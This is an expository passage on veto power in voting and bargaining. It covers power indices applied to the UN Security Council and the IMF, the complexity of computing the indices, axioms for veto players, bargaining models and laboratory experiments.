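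Abe's remedy is a single measure of concentration, the sum of the squared Deegan–Packel indices. It is high when the same members appear in many minimal winning coalitions, and for the present Council it is 0.081. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council with eleven permanent and fourteen elected members. If all eleven had a veto and a resolution also needed the support of four elected members, the measure would fall to 0.054, suggesting less concentrated power, but the share of coalitions able to pass a resolution would drop from 2.6% to 0.05%. The measure therefore doesn't show how vetoes affect a body's ability to act, and Abe notes that majority rule and unanimity receive the same score.

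### When a permanent member abstains

All of these calculations treat a vote as yes or no, but Council members can also abstain. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but since 1946 the Council has not treated an explicit abstention by one of them as a veto. In 1947 it extended this practice to permanent members who do not take part in the vote, and in 1950 to those who are absent. A resolution therefore passes if at least nine members vote yes and no permanent member votes no.

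Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, found that almost all the literature on voting power ignores abstention as a separate option and misdescribes real voting rules, including the Council's, to match. They suggest that scholars misread the rules because their theory led them to expect only yes and no votes. Their 1997 paper, *Ternary Voting Games*, had already added abstention as a third choice and extended both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices to cover it.

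Their 2014 paper applies the idea to the Council. A permanent member can vote yes, abstain or vote no. An elected member has only two options, because its abstention has the same effect as a no. There are therefore 3⁵ × 2¹⁰ = 248,832 possible voting patterns. Each abstention by a permanent member means that the resolution needs one more elected vote:

| Permanent members abstaining | Ways to choose them | Elected votes needed | Ways to get enough elected votes | Patterns that pass |
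|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 848 | 848 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 638 | 3,190 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 386 | 3,860 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 176 | 1,760 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 56 | 280 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | | | | 9,949 |

If all patterns are equally likely, a resolution passes 4.0% of the time. Felsenthal and Machover count a member as decisive if it could defeat the resolution by lowering its support one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no. An elected member is decisive when it is one of exactly nine yes votes, which happens in 3,003 patterns. A permanent member is also decisive in 3,003 such patterns, and in the 3,473 passing patterns in which it abstains, because a no would defeat the resolution, for a total of 6,476.

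| | Yes or no only | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index, permanent member | 0.1669 | 0.1038 |
| Banzhaf index, elected member | 0.0165 | 0.0481 |
| Share of all five permanent members | 83% | 52% |
| Power to prevent action, permanent member | 1 | 1 |
| Power to prevent action, elected member | 0.099 | 0.302 |

Elected members gain power because a resolution often needs more than four of their votes. Each permanent member keeps complete power to prevent action because it can still vote no.

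Two assumptions affect the fall in the permanent members' share from 83% to 52%. Felsenthal and Machover assume that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no, which they admit is debatable. The one-step rule also leaves out cases where a permanent member votes yes alongside nine or more others, even though it could defeat the resolution by switching straight to no. Counting every resolution that a permanent member could defeat would raise the five members' share to 62%.

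Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Equitable representation in councils*, let countries vote for, vote against or abstain, and ask whether the Council gives the world's citizens equal influence. In their model each country first holds a national vote, and it abstains on the Council if too few people vote for or against a motion to give a clear mandate. The model also accounts for how often each country sits on the Council. The United Kingdom has 21.3 times the voting power that equal influence would justify, and China has 3.8 times. The figures differ because China has far more people, although both countries have the same seat and veto. Africa has about a third of its fair share of voting power, and Eastern Europe has about double. Their standard does not rule out vetoes as such.

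### Preferences and threats

A more basic objection is that the indices ignore what the members want. They treat a coalition of allies as no more likely than one of rivals. The usual defence is that an index describes the rules, which outlast any particular set of governments. Penrose added that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is closer to random than it seems to the voter. Coleman made the more modest claim that his measures are useful to someone trying to predict behaviour, though they do not predict it themselves.

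One way to include politics is to rule out some coalitions. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) calculates the Banzhaf index when two members of the Council refuse to vote together, with no abstentions. If two elected members quarrel, the index of each falls from 0.0165 to 0.0150, while that of the other eight elected members rises to 0.0206 and that of each permanent member falls to 0.1610. If an elected member quarrels with a permanent one, the elected member's index falls to 0, because every winning coalition contains the permanent member. The permanent member still has a swing in every winning coalition that remains.

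A fuller approach, the Shapley–Owen index, places each member at a point that represents its preferred policy. For each direction in which a proposal might move policy, members join the coalition in order of how much they like that direction. A member's index is its chance of being pivotal over all directions. Godfrey calculates the index for positions that represent the members of the Security Council. Political scientists can estimate such positions from past votes.

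The result can differ greatly from the other indices. Suppose the Council only decides whether to tighten or loosen sanctions, and of its fifteen members, one permanent member is the most in favour of sanctions and another is the least. The member least in favour joins last and is pivotal when a proposal would tighten sanctions, and the member most in favour is pivotal when a proposal would loosen them. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, these two members score 1/2 each and the other three permanent members score 0, even though all five have the same veto. The other three vetoes add nothing as long as a member with a stronger objection can already block the proposal, but that could change with the next election.

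Voting records can miss a veto's influence, because a veto can work without being cast. A permanent member can tell the sponsors of a draft that it will vote no unless they change the text. If they do, the resolution is recorded as passing with that member's support. If they give up, there may be no vote to record. The swing-based indices also miss this influence, because they measure only the ability to defeat a given proposal.

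Rushdi and Rushdi describe an index by Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén that partly accounts for such threats. Napel and Widgrén call the elected members "inferior" players. A permanent member can replace any elected member with another, but elected members cannot replace a permanent member. The index keeps the permanent members' Banzhaf swings and sets those of inferior players to 0. The five permanent members then hold all the power, just as they receive the whole prize in the core.

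## How voting weights create a veto, and how the indices respond

Many bodies give members different numbers of votes and pass a proposal once its supporters have enough votes. This can give a member a veto even if the rules don't explicitly grant one.

In a weighted voting game, each player i has a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota q. Let w(N) be the total weight of all the players. Player i has a veto exactly when

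w(N) − wᵢ < q,

which means that everyone else together falls short of the quota. This is the shortcut test, which is reliable here because adding members never lowers a coalition's weight. Put differently, wᵢ must be larger than w(N) − q, the number of votes a proposal can do without.

The same test applies to groups. Players whose combined weight exceeds w(N) − q can block a proposal together, even if none of them can do so alone. In the parliament under the 80% rule, a proposal can pass without 20 of the votes, so C and D, with 15 each, can block it together but not alone.

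Weights can also reproduce vetoes that a rule grants to named members. Rushdi and Rushdi write the Security Council's rule, without abstentions, as a weighted game with 7 votes for each permanent member, 1 for each elected member and a quota of 39. The five permanent members have 35 votes, so they need four elected members to reach the quota. If one permanent member is missing, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes. One can find these weights by starting with one vote per member and a quota of nine, then giving each permanent member 6 extra votes and raising the quota by 30. Five extra votes each would not be enough, because the quota would then be 34 and fourteen members could reach it without the fifth permanent member.

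### Raising the quota

Suppose four players have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. As the quota rises from 6 to 10, the number of votes a proposal can lose and still pass falls from 4 to 0, and the players gain vetoes in order from heaviest to lightest.

| Quota | Veto players | Shapley–Shubik index of players 1, 2, 3, 4 | Player 1's Banzhaf index, normalised | Player 1's Banzhaf index, absolute |
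|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | 5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/8 |
| 7 | 1 | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 8 | 1, 2 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | all | 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Player 1's Shapley–Shubik index rises when player 1 alone gains a veto, then falls as others gain vetoes too. At a quota of 7, player 1 can no longer win with player 3 alone, so player 1 loses a swing in that pair. But players 2, 3 and 4 can no longer win without player 1, so player 1 gains a swing in the coalition of all four. The Shapley–Shubik index gives a swing in a pair a weight of 1/12 and a swing in the coalition of all four a weight of 1/4, so player 1's index rises by 1/6. The absolute Banzhaf index gives both swings the same weight, so player 1's value does not change.

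By Coleman's two measures, player 1's power to prevent action rises from 5/7 to 1 at that step, while its power to initiate action falls from 5/9 to 5/11.

Player 4 has no power when the quota is 9, because the other three must all agree and then need nobody else. Luxembourg was in a similar position in the early Council of the European Communities, where its vote could never change the result. When the quota is 10, player 4 has as much power as player 1, despite having a quarter of player 1's weight.

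### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has 191 members. Their votes depend mainly on how much money they contribute. The IMF calls these contributions quotas, but they are unrelated to the quota of a voting game. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) lists 831,394 votes for the United States, or 16.49% of the total.

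Most decisions of the IMF's Board of Governors need half of the votes, but some need more. *The International Monetary Fund*, by the Congressional Research Service, gives the higher thresholds as 70% and 85%, depending on the issue. The other 190 members together have 83.51% of the votes, so the United States has a veto at 85% but not at 70%. No other member has a veto, since Japan, the next largest, has 6.14%. Japan, China and Germany together have 17.53%, enough to block a decision that needs 85%, but Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short with 14.15%.

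The veto has twice held up an increase in the IMF's resources. In December 2010 the governors agreed on reforms that would also give more weight to countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico. The reforms needed formal acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes (Congressional Research Service 2015). Congress had still not approved them when that report was published, and they took effect only in 2016.

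In December 2023 the IMF's governors proposed raising every member's contribution by half, which requires the consent of members with at least 85% of total contributions. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members with 72.78% had consented by 29 October 2025, not including the United States. The United States makes about 17.4% of contributions, so the other 58 members that had not consented could add only about 9.8 points, short of the 12.22 still needed.

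The IMF's Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority. It moved the deadline to May 2026 and then to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In April the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year (Reuters, *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower*, 2026). In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to secure that approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). The US administration supports the increase, so in practice Congress holds this veto, and it blocks the increase by not acting.

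Petróczy calculates the normalised Banzhaf index for each country at many thresholds:

| Country | Share of votes | Banzhaf index, 50% threshold | Banzhaf index, 85% threshold | Power to prevent action, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% | 1 |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.91% | just under 1 |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.91% | just under 1 |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.91% | just under 1 |
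| France | 4.03% | 3.70% | 2.89% | 0.99 |
| Italy | 3.02% | 2.78% | 2.82% | 0.97 |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% | 0.94 |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.59% | 0.89 |

The last column gives each country's index divided by the American one, calculated from Petróczy's figures. Because the United States has a swing in every winning coalition, this ratio is the share of winning coalitions in which the country has a swing.

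By the Banzhaf index, the United States has about eight times as much power when it has no veto as when it has one, and at the 85% threshold, it has the same power as Japan. This is because the index treats all coalitions as equally likely. Few coalitions reach 85% of the votes, and those that do usually exceed it only slightly, so most of them would fail if they lost Japan or even Brazil. But when a proposal has wide support, such as from members with 95% of the votes, the United States can defeat it by changing sides and Japan cannot.

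The Shapley–Shubik index gives much more weight to large coalitions. A rough calculation treats the other 190 members as a very large number of tiny voters who arrive at a steady rate. With an 85% threshold, the United States is decisive if the voters ahead of it have at least 68.51% of all votes, or 82% of the other members' votes. This happens about 18% of the time. With a 50% threshold, the figure is just under 20%. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore hardly changes when the threshold rises from 50% to 85%, while the other index falls by seven-eighths.

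Petróczy finds that thresholds of 58% to 60% bring IMF members' Banzhaf indices closest to their shares of the votes. At 58%, the American index would be 16.94%, and about 26% of coalitions could pass a decision. The lower threshold would remove the American veto, but the United States could block the change because amending the IMF's founding articles needs 85% of the votes.

### Easy to find, hard to measure

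To find the veto players in a weighted game, one adds up the weights, subtracts each player's weight from the total, and compares the result with the quota. For the IMF, that takes 191 checks. If the heaviest player has no veto, nobody does, so a single check can be enough.

The indices depend on the coalitions in which each player has a swing, and the IMF's members can form 2¹⁹¹ coalitions, or about 3 × 10⁵⁷. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) reviews research on computing the indices without checking every coalition. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved that calculating the Shapley–Shubik index exactly is #P-complete, and Prasad and Kelly proved the same for the Banzhaf index. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the ways to choose items that fit in a knapsack. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give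 a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even approximating the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP.

In general, finding out whether a change of rule would give a member more power is no easier than computing the exact indices. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) prove in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* that deciding which of two weighted games gives a player the higher index is PP-complete for both indices. PP is a class of yes-or-no problems about as hard as the counting problems in #P.

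These results concern games whose weights can be very large numbers. If the weights are moderate, a computer can go through the players one at a time and count how many coalitions have each possible total weight. Computing every player's Banzhaf index this way takes a number of steps proportional to the number of players times the quota. For the IMF with an 85% quota, that is about 800 million steps, which a laptop can easily do. But adding one digit to every weight multiplies the number of steps by ten.

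The indices are also easy to compute for games with only a few different weights, because one can count coalitions by how many members of each weight they contain, without listing them. Aziz and Paterson's *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) gives a method of this kind that is fast for any fixed number of different weights. The Security Council needs only two weights, so its indices are easy to work out by hand.

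### What an index should do with a veto player

The indices disagree about veto players, and one way to choose between them is to ask which conditions a sensible index should meet. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) examines two such conditions, which Felsenthal and Machover proposed in a 1998 book. Under the added-blocker postulate, the ratio between any two existing members' power should not change when a new member with a veto joins and the rule otherwise stays the same, because every proposal then needs the new member's consent, whoever else supports it.

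Adding a veto player leaves the ratios between the existing players' Banzhaf indices unchanged, because each winning coalition gains the new member and everyone else keeps the same swings. The ratios between their Shapley–Shubik indices can change. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3, the first player needs either of the other two, who are substitutes, and the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Adding a player with weight 5 and raising the quota to 8 gives the new player and the first player 5/12 each and the two substitutes 1/12 each. The first player's index rises from four times that of each substitute to five times.

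| | First player | Second player | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index, before | 2/3 | 1/6 | 4 |
| Shapley–Shubik index, after | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5 |
| Banzhaf index, normalised, before | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3 |
| Banzhaf index, normalised, after | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 |

Felsenthal and Machover concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index is not a valid measure of influence. *Principal Component Analysis and Power Indices* (2026) proposes an index that passes the test, and proves this by treating the new veto player as a one-member second chamber. A player's score is the number of winning coalitions that include the player, minus half of all winning coalitions. This equals half the player's number of swings, so the index passes for the same reason as the Banzhaf index.

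The second condition, the blocker's share postulate, favours the Shapley–Shubik index. If a coalition of s members can win, the postulate requires a veto player to have at least 1/s of the total power. Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the quota is 7. The first player has a veto and can win with only the second, so its share should be at least 1/2. The players have 9, 7, 1, 1 and 1 swings respectively, which gives the first player a normalised Banzhaf index of 9/19, or 0.47. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 0.55.

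Abizadeh and Vetta reply that this condition concerns what a vote is worth, and a measure of influence need not obey it. For an outsider who would pay up to a fixed sum to get a proposal passed and knows nothing about the voters' views, the cheapest plan is to buy the votes of a smallest winning coalition. Every such coalition includes the veto player, so the veto player's vote is worth at least an equal share of the sum among the coalition's members. This argument is about dividing a prize, and it does not show that the Banzhaf index mismeasures influence.

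Abizadeh and Vetta replace the condition with one that compares a veto player with a dictator. If a coalition of s members can win, a veto player should have at least 1/s of the power a dictator would have. The absolute Banzhaf index still fails. When three voters must all agree, each scores 1/4, which is less than a third of a dictator's score of 1. Abizadeh and Vetta also argue that when veto players vote as a bloc, the bloc should have no more power than its members had separately. The Banzhaf index fails here too, since the three voters' combined score rises from 3/4 to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index passes, but it fails a stricter version in which only one member of the bloc needs a veto. In the substitutes case, O and A have a combined score of 5/6 separately and 1 as a bloc.

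The Recursive Measure, which Abizadeh and Vetta proposed earlier, gives partial credit to voters on the winning side who are not decisive. Such a voter gets its average score over the cases where one fewer person votes for the winning side. If three people vote yes and two votes are enough to win, each gets 2/3, because each would be decisive in two of the three cases with one fewer yes vote.

| Condition | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive Measure |
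|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a veto player leaves the others' relative power unchanged | passes | fails | passes |
| A veto player has at least 1/s of the total power | fails | passes | fails |
| A veto player has at least 1/s of a dictator's power | fails | passes | passes |
| A bloc of veto players has no more power than its members had | fails | passes | passes |
| The same for a bloc with at least one veto player | fails | fails | passes |

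Abizadeh and Vetta present their measure as the only one of the three that passes every reasonable test, but they chose the tests and rejected the one their measure fails. They also adjusted the added-blocker condition to compare power over yes outcomes separately from power over no outcomes, because their measure treats the two differently. They give reasons for both decisions, but another author could choose different tests.

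### Adding and removing vetoes on the Security Council

Suppose the Security Council gained another blocker, a sixth permanent member with a veto, and still needed four elected votes, with no abstentions. An existing permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index would fall from 0.196 to 0.165, and an elected member's from 0.0019 to 0.0010. The ratio of a permanent member's index to an elected member's would therefore rise from about 105 to about 157. The same ratio for the Banzhaf index would stay at about 10, so whether elected members lose power relative to the existing permanent members depends on the index.

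Abe applies his 2026 measure of concentration to many possible Councils, varying the number of seats and how many votes a resolution needs from each group. The concentration figures below come from his formula, and the last column shows how many coalitions could pass a resolution.

| Votes needed | Veto players | Concentration | Coalitions that can pass a resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 permanent, 4 of 10 elected (now) | 5 | 0.081 | 2.6% |
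| All 5 permanent, 5 of 10 elected | 5 | 0.075 | 1.9% |
| 4 of 5 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | none | 0.075 | 15.5% |
| All 6 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | 6 | 0.076 | 1.3% |
| 5 of 6 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | none | 0.071 | 9.1% |
| 5 of 11 permanent, 4 of 14 elected | none | 0.042 | 70% |

Abe points out that adding a sixth permanent seat while still requiring five permanent votes reduces concentration more than keeping the present five seats and requiring only four. Either change would also abolish every veto, because a resolution could pass even if one permanent member opposed it.

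The second and third rules get the same score, 0.075, although the third abolishes every veto and lets about eight times as many coalitions pass a resolution.

If resolutions needed only four of the five permanent members, and still needed four elected members, each permanent member's power to prevent action would fall from 1 to 2/3. But its absolute Banzhaf index would rise from 0.05 to 0.21, because fewer resolutions would fail regardless of its vote. An elected member's index would rise from 0.005 to 0.031. All fifteen members would be more likely to cast a deciding vote, but the permanent members would lose their vetoes. Any one of them can block this change, because an amendment to the Council's voting rule must be ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

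## What veto players obtain in bargaining

In the substitutes case, where O needs only one of two interchangeable firms, the core and the nucleolus give O the whole prize, but the Shapley value gives O only 2/3. If O needs any one of n − 1 other players, the Shapley value gives O 1 − 1/n of the prize, so adding rivals narrows the gap but never closes it. To find out which rule comes closer to what people would agree on, economists have analyzed move-by-move models of negotiation and run bargaining experiments in laboratories.

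### Offers, rejections and the serial rule

Arin, Feltkamp and Montero (2015), in *A bargaining procedure leading to the serial rule*, describe a negotiation that a veto player, O, conducts over several rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. O proposes a payoff for every player. The payoffs may add up to less than v(N).
2. The other players answer one at a time. A player who accepts keeps the proposed payoff.
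3. A player k who rejects can appeal to a fairness rule that an outside body, such as a court, enforces. The court works out m, the most that O could keep by forming a coalition without k and paying its other members their current payoffs. It then adds up what O and k have between them. Player k gets half of whatever exceeds m, or nothing if the sum is below m, and O gets the rest.
4. O makes a new proposal about whatever remains. The value of each coalition falls by what its members have already received.

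Suppose O and A can make 50, O and B can make 10, all three can make 80, and no other coalition makes anything. If O asks for all 80 at once, A rejects. O could make 10 with B, so A gets half of the other 70, which is 35, and O has 45 left. B then rejects. O could make 50 with A and keep 15 after paying A 35, so B gets half of the difference between 45 and 15, which is 15. O ends up with only 30.

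O does better by asking for less at a time:

| Round | Amount shared | O | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

In round 1, A gains nothing by rejecting, because O could make the same 10 with B. After that round, O and B can make nothing more without A, so A has a veto over the rest and gets an equal share of the next 40. O and A have then used up the 50 they can make without B, so B also has a veto over the last 30.

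These totals are the payoffs under Arin and Feltkamp's serial rule, which also has a formula. For each player i, let dᵢ be the most that any coalition can make without i. Nobody can make more than dᵢ unless i joins, so i in effect has a veto over everything above dᵢ. Number the players in order of their d values, starting with O, for whom d₁ = 0, and let dₙ₊₁ = v(N). Player k then gets

(dₖ₊₁ − dₖ)/k + (dₖ₊₂ − dₖ₊₁)/(k + 1) + … + (dₙ₊₁ − dₙ)/n.

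In the example, d is 0 for O, 10 for A and 50 for B. The nucleolus gives O, A and B 32½, 32½ and 15, and the Shapley value gives them 36⅔, 31⅔ and 11⅔. Arin and colleagues prove that a veto player never gets less from the serial rule than from the nucleolus. They also note that if each player claims v(N) − dᵢ, the serial rule matches the medieval scholar Abraham ibn Ezra's rule for dividing an estate.

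*Coalitional Games with Veto Players* (Arin, Feltkamp and Montero 2012), an earlier version of the work, includes a short proof that the serial rule is always in the core. For any coalition S, let j be the player outside S with the lowest d. S can make at most dⱼ. The serial rule pays everything below dⱼ to players with lower d values, all of whom belong to S, so the members of S together receive at least what they could make by leaving.

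The negotiation needs several rounds because a single round can leave part of the total unclaimed. In the earlier five-player game with a total of 12, O gets only 4 under the nucleolus. With one round, O would rather propose 8 for itself and nothing for the others. None of them gains by rejecting, because O could still make 8 if any one of them were missing. The remaining 4 then goes unclaimed. With more rounds, all five players have a veto over that 4 and share it equally. In general, the number of rounds must be at least one less than the number of players.

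The serial rule is the only outcome if the players who respond consider only the current round and O plans ahead. If everyone plans ahead, the order of replies matters. Arin and colleagues give a five-player example in which players 1 and 2 both have a veto, player 1 makes the proposals, and the total is 51. The serial rule gives each veto player about 20.17. But if player 2 replies before player 3, player 1 can wait until the second-last round and propose 10, 10 and 5 for the first three players and nothing for the others. Player 3 rejects the 5, which goes to player 1, because rejecting it lets player 3 get 5.2 in the last round, when all five players share the remaining 26 equally. Player 1 finishes with 20.2 and player 2 with only 15.2. If players with lower d values always reply later, player 2 can respond to any such transfer, and the serial rule is again the only outcome.

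In the substitutes case, this procedure gives the same outcome as the core. If O proposes to keep everything, A gains nothing by rejecting, because O could make the whole prize with B. But the fairness rule assumes that B would accept a payoff of 0 while A complains. The procedure therefore does not account for pacts between A and B, and neither does the core.

### Proposals, votes and deadlines

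In a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, a committee divides a fixed sum. A randomly chosen member proposes a division and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the committee draws a new proposer and tries again. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) calls this the workhorse model of the field.

Winter (1994) added veto players in *Voting And Vetoing* and found that members without a veto earn nothing in any equilibrium. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) analyze a version with a deadline in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*. Three members divide 120 points, and each is equally likely to propose. A proposal needs the support of O and one other member, as in the substitutes case. If 20 proposals fail, everyone gets nothing.

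In the last round, any proposer can take all 120 points, because the others would get nothing by refusing. Each member therefore expects 40 before anyone knows who will propose. In the round before, a proposer has to offer a partner 40 and can keep 80. A or B must make that offer to O, but O can make it to either of them. O is therefore in every deal and expects 53⅓, while A and B expect 33⅓ each.

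Each earlier round cuts A's expected payoff by a sixth. Suppose A and B each expect y if the current proposal fails, so O expects 120 − 2y. If A proposes, A gives O that amount and keeps 2y. If O proposes, A receives y with probability ½. If B proposes, A gets nothing. Each player proposes with probability ⅓, so A expects ⅓ × 2y + ⅙ × y, or ⅚y.

| Rounds before the deadline | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
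|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O's expected share | 33% | 44% | 68% | 87% | 98% |
| Expected share of A, and of B | 33% | 28% | 16% | 6% | 1% |

A short deadline can therefore remove most of a veto's value, and Winter studied deadlines as a way to limit veto players. Delay can also limit them if it shrinks the amount being divided. If there is no deadline but only a fraction δ of the money remains after each failed proposal, the same reasoning gives O an expected share of (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). This share is 84% if each failure destroys 5% of the money, but only 43% if it destroys half.

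### A share that ratchets upward

Many committees meet repeatedly, and their last decision stands until they agree on a new one. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models such a committee. In each period, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and the proposal passes if the veto player O and one other member vote for it. If it fails, the previous period's division applies again.

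Suppose the current division of 100 is 20 for O, 80 for A and nothing for B. O can offer B a small share and take the rest of A's money. B will not accept almost nothing, because B may propose next time and could then take A's 80. In the equilibrium that Nunnari describes, B asks for a fraction δ/(3 − 2δ) of A's share, where δ measures how much the members care about the next period compared with the present one. When O next proposes, A has nothing and will accept an even smaller share.

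| Times O has proposed | O's share if δ = 1/2 | O's share if δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 95 | 80 |
| 3 | 98.75 | 90 |

Proposals by A and B do not reverse these gains. Once either A or B has nothing, O vetoes any cut to its share, so A and B can only take money from each other. Nunnari calls this a ratchet effect. Patient members slow O's gains because they demand more in return for their votes, but O's share still approaches the whole sum.

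O may even accept a loss to start the process. If O has 30, A has 50 and B has 20, and δ is 3/4, O will vote for A's proposal to give O 20, A 80 and B nothing. O can then win B's vote in a later period by offering 40, instead of the 55 that B would have wanted under the old division.

O's share also stays where it started if O can never propose, but even with a small chance to propose, O ends up with nearly everything, though more slowly.

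Other outcomes are possible when players are patient. Nunnari finds that when δ is above about 0.68, a division that gives something to all three members can last indefinitely in some equilibria. He also discusses a model by Diermeier and colleagues in which the committee divides objects that cannot be split, such as posts. In that model, the members without a veto protect each other, and with three members, a stable division gives the two without a veto the same amount.

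*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for players who divide a new dollar in each period. If they are patient enough, even a division that gives a player without a veto nearly the whole dollar can last, because anyone who helps the veto player overturn it can be punished later. But a veto player who can make and receive secret payments takes the entire dollar every period, because the others cannot punish a deal they do not see.

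### Right shoes and left shoes

Psychologists and economists began to test veto games with real people in the 1970s. In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability on Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) told one player that he owned a right shoe and the others that they each owned a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points, and single shoes were worthless. This is the substitutes case, but with two to six rivals instead of exactly two.

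The subjects were 250 male students in 50 groups of three to seven. They sat behind partitions, sent written offers and kept the same role for at least ten deals. Half the groups could also exchange written messages. The students received course credit for taking part, so they bargained for points rather than money.

| Players | Veto player's average, no messages | Veto player's average, with messages | Shapley value | Core and nucleolus |
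|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 100 |

The veto player received 99 points or more in only 60 of the 500 deals, and 36 of those were in the seven-player groups. Murnighan and Roth conclude that the Shapley value predicts the results better than the core. But part of its success comes from averaging the results with and without messages, since the Shapley value lies between the two in most group sizes.

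Without messages, the veto player's average rose from 70.6 points in the first deal to 86.8 in the tenth, and by the end the core fitted the results slightly better than the Shapley value. The left-shoe owners gradually began to undercut one another, as the argument for the core assumes. With messages, the average also started at 70.6 but reached only 73.4, so experience moved the outcome much less towards the core.

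The messages explain this result, as more than half of the 1,845 that students sent were between left-shoe owners trying to limit the veto player's earnings. One read, "Everyone propose a 20-point-each agreement. It's for our own good!" In groups of five and seven, the veto player earned less when there were more of these messages, but there was no clear link in groups of other sizes. The core does not account for such pacts. If the left-shoe owners had acted as one player, the Shapley value and the nucleolus would both have given the veto player 50. The veto player's average earnings with messages were all above that, so the pacts seem to have held only in part.

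The veto player's payoff rose clearly when the group grew from three players to four and from six to seven, but hardly at all in between. In two earlier studies that Murnighan and Roth summarise, veto players averaged about 65 points in groups of three and 89 in groups of seven to twelve. In the largest of those groups, messages no longer stopped the veto player's payoff from rising, perhaps because so many people found it hard to keep a pact.

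Only 17 of the 500 deals in these games included everyone, and 11 of those came from three-player groups with messages. The Tinbergen Institute's *Unstructured Bargaining Experiment on Three-person Cooperative Games* (2019) describes a later experiment with ten three-player games, in which people formed the grand coalition more often when the core was larger. The shoe game fits this pattern, since its core is a single division.

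### Bargaining face to face

In Murnighan (1983), *Coalitions in Decision Making Groups*, master's students bargained face to face, without partitions, in groups of five. Each student represented an engineering department, and the group divided $100,000 in imaginary research grants twelve times per session. Nineteen groups played four games in which one department had to be part of every deal. Students could earn a top grade by scoring above the average of others in the same position, so veto players had good reason to push for more.

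When the players could see one another, veto players averaged between 60% and 80% of the money, compared with about 90% in an earlier study of the same games in which they could not. Many more deals also included all five players. Murnighan suggests that the weaker players could put more social pressure on someone they could see, and that veto players feared revenge in later sessions. Players did threaten revenge, but those who had previously held the veto did not earn significantly less afterwards. Groups also seemed to settle quickly on a reasonable share for the veto player, and the others could unite against a veto player who ignored it. The Shapley value again predicted the players' overall payoffs better than the core.

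### Votes in the laboratory

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested Winter's model with committees of three, some with a veto player and some without, and varied the cost of delay. Sung's thesis on the same subject, which *Dissertation abstract* summarises, compared committees that lost 5% of the money when a proposal failed with committees that lost 50%. For those two costs, the model with no deadline predicts the following:

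| Predicted share of the money | A failure destroys 5% | A failure destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|
| O keeps, when O proposes | 92% | 86% |
| Least that O accepts from A or B | 80% | 21% |
| Least that A or B accepts from O | 8% | 14% |
| Proposer keeps, if nobody has a veto | 68% | 83% |

In *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, veto players who proposed got significantly more than other proposers, but less than the model predicts. Committees with a veto player also took longer to agree, especially when delay cost little, although the model predicts no delay. Most of the extra delay occurred because proposals by members without a veto often failed at first. A possible reason is that, as the table shows, A has to offer O 80% of the money when delay costs little, and a proposer may well think that O does not deserve so much.

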